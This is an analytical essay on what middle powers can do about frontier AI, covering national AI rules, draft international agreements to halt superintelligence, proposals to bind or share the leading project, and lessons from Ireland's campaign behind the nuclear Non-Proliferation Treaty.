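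Small states have mostly used international bodies to help one another. In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which collects advice from members of a forum that Singapore leads at the UN. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted an African AI summit in Kigali, where governments backed a joint declaration and a proposed $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. These efforts may help governments buy and use AI more sensibly, but they put little pressure on the companies that build it.

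Singapore has also tried to influence the research itself. In 2025 it brought together scientists from American, Chinese and other institutions, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research and published them as the *Singapore Consensus*. Singapore's good relations with both producer states helped. Researchers at the leading laboratories may take up some of the priorities, though it would be hard to prove that the meeting was the reason.

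Some countries have even less say. No African country was among the eleven non-members that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to Schwab and colleagues. The convention, opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. The Lowy Institute argues that middle powers such as Australia should build influence by working with like-minded countries and helping neighbours develop their own expertise, because it is harder for any one country to dominate AI if many others have a stake in it.

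### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what non-producers have done at home. They searched for rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU, from France and Japan to Peru and Nigeria, up to 30 July 2026. They worked from the original laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the results. The study covers four kinds of rule:

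- duties to assess large-scale risks
- evaluation of models and checks on developers' claims
- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

The researchers also recorded the absence of a rule as a result when a full search found none. They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Eleven jurisdictions had provisions in all four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

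Very few of these rules apply to the companies that build models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, require a developer to do anything. The study's summary leaves out the Korean provision and says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Most evaluation provisions let organisations assess themselves. Only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

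Even the EU and South Korea set different thresholds for training compute. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's corresponding class starts at 10^26 operations, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore meets the EU's threshold but not South Korea's.

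Schwab and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was bound to do well. They also left out military AI and examined legal texts rather than practice. Looking only at texts can make a country's rules seem weaker than they are. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency only recommended openness about AI, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

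### Whether outside rules can reach development

Leicht thinks middle powers have overestimated what such rules can do. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, he wrote that policy made where AI is developed has outsized leverage over the whole world. His later view, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, is harsher. He argues that the AI Act has faltered and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. In his view, the EU could once regulate foreign technology companies without attracting much attention, but the US government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI.

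Events since August support part of this. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine for OpenAI could start a trade dispute. But the Commission's powers over frontier models took effect on time, and it used them within a month. Schwab and colleagues note that most of the jurisdictions they studied already do what Leicht recommends, since their rules mainly cover buyers and users of AI.

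The reply to Leicht is that timing matters more than location. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that EU requirements could change how companies build frontier models if the EU specifies them early enough. If a developer knows two years ahead that the EU will want proof that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, it can remove dangerous material from the training data and test for the problem during development. If the demand comes after training, the cheapest response is to add a filter and write a report.

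This is plausible, but it requires regulators to know what to ask for before the model exists. Schwab and colleagues found that most rules on testing name a type of test without saying what counts as passing. Without a defined passing standard, developers can't build a model to meet these rules.

Governments can also set requirements as customers. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires a check before a system goes into use and another after any major update to the model. It binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, a developer that wanted their business would have a reason to prepare it before each release. It would have much less reason to prepare that evidence for a model it kept for its own research.

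## Agreements to halt superintelligence or bind whoever builds it

Better access, stronger bargaining and stricter testing would still let the companies and governments in the race decide its outcome. Some researchers instead want to stop everyone from building superintelligence or limit what the winner can do with it. Others would give more countries a share in the leading project. No government has put any of these ideas into practice, so the best evidence comes from earlier agreements, especially the one that limits nuclear weapons.

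### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Some researchers want middle powers to refuse the "Vassal's Wager", their term for allying with a country that may build superintelligence, because an ally has little control over whether that country builds it safely. They have drafted an agreement under which middle powers would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building it.

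Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country carried on with dangerous AI research and refused inspection, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggers which penalty, so outsiders would know the limits. All members would impose each penalty together to spread any retaliation across the group.

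The most drastic clause would have members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would entitle them to use force in self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it no further than attacks that are about to happen. Training a model is neither, so the clause would change the law considerably.

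The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU has about 18 per cent of world output but less than 6 per cent of the population. With Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, it would have roughly 30 per cent of output but only 9 per cent of the population. The EU and India could meet both requirements alone, but India signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Without India, the rich democracies would need about four more countries as populous as Brazil to meet the population requirement.

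The drafters expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because countries that stay out would lose more trade. They hope that eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and that both would decide to stop racing.

### American pressure, timing and the danger of war

A dispute over shipping shows how the United States might respond. In April 2025, 63 countries, including China, India, Japan and every EU member, backed a plan at the UN's shipping agency to cut ships' carbon emissions, according to gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year*. Before countries met that October to decide whether to adopt it, the US government said it might keep supporters' ships out of American ports, restrict visas for their crews and impose sanctions on officials. ESG Today's *International agreement to decarbonize shipping delayed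 after threats from U.S* reports that 57 countries then voted to postpone the decision for a year, with 49 against and 21 abstaining. At least 14 of the 63 supporters therefore did not vote to go ahead.

The United States would probably fight much harder to protect its AI industry than to avoid a charge on shipping. The drafters accept that the United States could pressure members one at a time, and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving the coalition. These might keep members from leaving, but would also make governments more reluctant to join. The drafters also argue, more convincingly, that a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end its independence. Few governments have said anything like that in public.

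Timing is a similar problem. The drafters think economic pressure could be enough if the coalition forms early. Later, if American or Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was only a few years away, they might accept enormous losses for a chance of total victory. But the danger will be easiest to believe in when superintelligence is close, so few governments would see a need for the coalition when it would be most effective.

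Some governments have begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had jointly called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain did not sign, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement. In October, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). These conditions are much milder than an embargo, so Washington might have less reason to retaliate.

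Using force would be much more dangerous than using trade. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a nuclear-armed state might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories if it expected superintelligence to make its nuclear deterrent useless. The attacker might gamble that the war would stay limited, especially if it used only conventional weapons or cyberattacks. A treaty that authorised such attacks might deter a project, but it would also give the builder a reason to hide its work and speed it up. Most middle powers could not credibly threaten the United States, since few have nuclear weapons and many depend on American forces for their defence.

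### The draft that starts with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, starts from the opposite position. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries with no enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years.

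The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could make a small run as dangerous as a large one. People could keep using existing AI.

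These limits would affect many countries far from the frontier. South Korea's A.X K1 model took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, twice the proposed maximum, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk only when its training takes ten times that maximum. A health ministry that ran an open model on its own 5,000 chips would have to let international inspectors monitor how it used them.

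The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council. They could add other states, particularly ones with leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The Netherlands might get a seat because of ASML, but a country without such leverage, such as Kenya, almost certainly would not.

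Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and could no longer sell AI services to members. MIRI also proposes incentives to join, such as use of the coalition's computing clusters and, for poorer countries, help paying for monitoring. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* describes narrow military operations as a last resort. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters, and would still face these measures if it later joined the race.

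Both drafts allow force, but a threat from the United States and China together would be far more credible than one from a group of middle powers. The drafts could also take effect one after the other, since the middle-power coalition is meant to push the superpowers into an inspection system, and its drafters name MIRI's as a suitable one.

### Why the two superpowers might agree

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too, because even the winner could face a war, lose control of the AI, or lose its democracy to whoever runs the AI.

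Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gets a payoff of 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If it gives its rival a probability p of holding back, it expects 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p is above one half. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better at any value of p, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

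If Katzke and Futerman are right, good inspection could be enough to prevent the race, because it would raise each side's confidence in the other. Other countries could help, for example by supplying inspectors whom both superpowers trust. But if leaders value winning more than these numbers imply, better inspection will not change their minds.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspection to be fairly easy because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one. MIRI's draft therefore needs inspectors at every large cluster.

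Neither superpower seems close to agreeing. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but reached no significant agreement, according to Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026).

### Superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries

If nobody stops the race, other countries could still try to limit what the winner does. In 2026, Forethought proposed a two-stage plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Success at either stage would be enough.

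In the first stage, these countries would keep as much economic and military strength as they could while AI advanced quickly. They could host data centres, keep China as an alternative, and invest heavily in American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Those with nuclear weapons would make sure that some of their weapons could survive a first strike.

The second stage applies if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would first ask it to slow down. They would also demand that it design its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. In return, other countries would cooperate with the United States and leave its data centres alone, and it could still become as rich as it liked.

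This is a direct attempt to solve Fearon's commitment problem. A future president could break a promise not to attack, but not if the machines needed for the attack refused to carry it out.

Forethought itself raises the main objections. For the limit to be binding, the United States would have to be unable to remove it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane. Other countries would also find it very hard to check whether the limit was binding. Inspecting the training run would not be enough, because they would need to know whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower this one, a judgment Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

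By Pettit's standard, such a limit might only replace one form of domination with another. Other countries would no longer be at the mercy of the United States, but everyone, including Americans, would depend on an AI that nobody could overrule, even to correct any mistake its designers had made.

A weaker limit might still be useful if removing it took many people several months of visible work. Other countries would have some warning, and American officials who opposed an attack would have time to object. Forethought suggests asking now for published rules on how AI systems in the US government behave, and for military AI that obeys international law. These requests are modest enough to be realistic, but they would not restrain a government determined to ignore them.

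Even a limit that worked perfectly would leave countries without their own AGI largely as dependent as they are. An AI that refused to invade Canada could still let its owner stop selling services to Canadian hospitals. Forethought mentions a version that would also guarantee equal access to frontier AI, but this version would be just as hard to enforce.

### A share in the leading project

Countries could avoid some of these problems by helping to run the project that builds AGI. Forethought considers, in its note on world government, how such a project should work if it might end up ruling the world. It prefers a group of democratic governments to a company or a single state, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It does not claim that a joint project is the best choice overall.

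Each member would have a fixed number of votes, and larger countries would have more. Forethought wants the numbers fixed because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It rejects one vote per country because each of about 100 small states would then have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. If votes were proportional to economic output, the United States would have a little under half of them in a project with the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, so almost all the other members would have to vote together to outvote it.

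The first rules would be temporary, as they were at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States held most of the votes at first and accepted a smaller share in the permanent agreement, but it still wanted other countries to join and use the satellites. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less reason to give up votes when the temporary rules ran out.

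Forethought would leave most of the world out of the project. It doubts that the United States would ever accept a global democracy, and is reluctant to give authoritarian states formal power. Countries outside the project would get large benefits from AGI and credible assurances about their sovereignty, though Forethought does not explain in the note what would make the assurances credible.

A shared project could weaken the countries it excludes. If the United States built AGI alone, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies. If those three joined the project, they would each gain a vote, but no country left outside could make a comparable threat. Brazil, for example, would face a bloc stronger than the United States alone.

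### Ireland's campaign at the United Nations

A small state has helped start a major agreement on a dangerous technology before. In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began a campaign to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them at the time, and France was close to having them.

Aiken argued in *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958) that the danger would grow much faster than the number of nuclear states. He said the weapons would become cheaper and reach governments or revolutionary groups with less to lose, and that one old bomb used in a local quarrel could start a world war. He proposed that nuclear states supply no weapons to other states while talks on a test ban continued, and that states without nuclear weapons make none.

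Aiken expected critics to say that this would divide the world into nuclear "haves" and "have nots". He replied that a state loses no sovereignty by choosing not to use a right it has. He took more seriously the objection that nobody could reliably detect a secret transfer of weapons. He answered that a nuclear state would gain little from one, since it would be giving away part of its own power.

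NATO members disliked the plan because the United States wanted to share control of some nuclear weapons with them. Aiken withdrew his draft resolution and asked for a vote on a single paragraph about the danger. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained, including those aligned with the West, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. At home, opposition politicians complained that a tiny country had no business lecturing the great powers and would only annoy its friends.

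He brought the idea back every year. The General Assembly passed a first Irish resolution in 1959 and a stronger one in 1960, by 68 votes to none with 26 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, 1960). Both called only for voluntary and temporary restraint. The breakthrough came after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961 and the United States decided to support the idea.

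The Irish diplomat Seán Ronan described the final negotiations in a confidential report, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961). Ireland showed its draft to American, Soviet, British, French and other diplomats before the session. It moved the wording on inspection to a less prominent place to please the Soviet Union. It also declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution on whether countries would refuse to host an ally's nuclear weapons, but voted for it. Ten countries, including the United States, opposed the Swedish resolution. France would have abstained on the Irish resolution, so Ireland arranged for the Assembly to adopt it without a vote on 4 December.

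The resolution called for a treaty but left the details to the nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the talks that followed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Aiken's patience mattered, but he succeeded only when both superpowers decided a treaty would serve their interests.

### What the non-nuclear states gained and gave up

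The obligations come from United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The last column shows how each has turned out.

| Article | Obligation | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| II and III | Non-nuclear states give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections | Most have complied, though North Korea left and built a bomb |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those that can will help others do so | Many countries have civilian nuclear programmes under inspection |
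| V | Non-nuclear states get cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | The technology never proved useful |
| VI | All members negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 |

The non-nuclear states' main gain was safety from one another. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. West Germany's neighbours, for example, did not have to live next to a West German bomb, and West Germany saved the cost of building one.

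The nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain much less faithfully. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, the five recognised nuclear powers had a passage removed that called on them to begin disarmament talks. The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators also dropped a statement that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle those five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Non-nuclear states had kept an obligation that inspectors could check, while the obligation the nuclear states took on in return had no deadline or penalty.

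### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aiken asked the superpowers to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which the superpowers already had. A 1959 Irish memorandum, which Boland sent to the UN, sought an agreement under which the existing nuclear powers "would remain the sole possessors", and this suited those powers very well. A halt to superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something they are still trying to build. The closest AI equivalent to Aiken's treaty would let those two countries continue and forbid all others to try, which is the outcome most middle powers fear.

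Most countries also lost little in daily life by giving up nuclear weapons, because they could still use nuclear power. The useful and dangerous parts of AI are much harder to separate. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help protect the bank or rob it, so a country that accepted strict limits might give up some of the benefits too.

The nuclear treaty took more than 11 years from Aiken's first proposal to its entry into force. If superintelligence is three to five years away, as some company heads believe, a campaign that took as long would finish too late. A few nuclear states could also restrain one another during those years, but the first state with superintelligence might have no equal to restrain it.

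### How a halt could hurt countries outside the race

A halt would delay any benefits of superintelligence, including for countries that had no part in the race. Suppose a ten-year halt lowered the risk of human extinction from 10 per cent, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept, to 5 per cent. In a country of 50 million people, that would save 2.5 million lives on average. If better medicine from superintelligence would have saved 100,000 of its people a year, the delay would lead to a million deaths, so the halt would be worthwhile. If the halt lowered the risk by only one percentage point, it would save 500,000 lives, half the number lost through the delay. A country's view of a halt should therefore depend heavily on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is and how much safer a delay would make it.

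Poor countries may lose less from a delay than these numbers suggest, at least until their clinics can make full use of existing AI.

MIRI's draft could also preserve the present inequality for as long as the halt lasted. American companies could keep selling models they had already trained with far more than 10^24 operations, but nobody else could legally train a rival on that scale. The first premise of the dependence argument, that other countries cannot build frontier AI, would then be true by law. The frontier premium would stop growing, but open models could no longer catch up by using more compute, and the ban on research would block most other ways.

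Who controls the agreement would matter just as much. If the United States and China decided that superintelligence was safe, they could lift the ban for themselves and keep it for everyone else. They would share a monopoly on a technology that could produce most new inventions, not just weapons. Other countries would have submitted their chips for inspection and shut down their most advanced research, so they would be in a weak position to object.

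Non-producers could reduce this risk by asking for seats on the council, a guaranteed supply of existing frontier models and a rule that any project after the halt be joint. They would also need the agreement to expire on a set date unless they renewed it. The nuclear treaty had such a date, 25 years after it took effect, which gave non-nuclear states a chance to demand progress on disarmament before they agreed to continue. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost that leverage.
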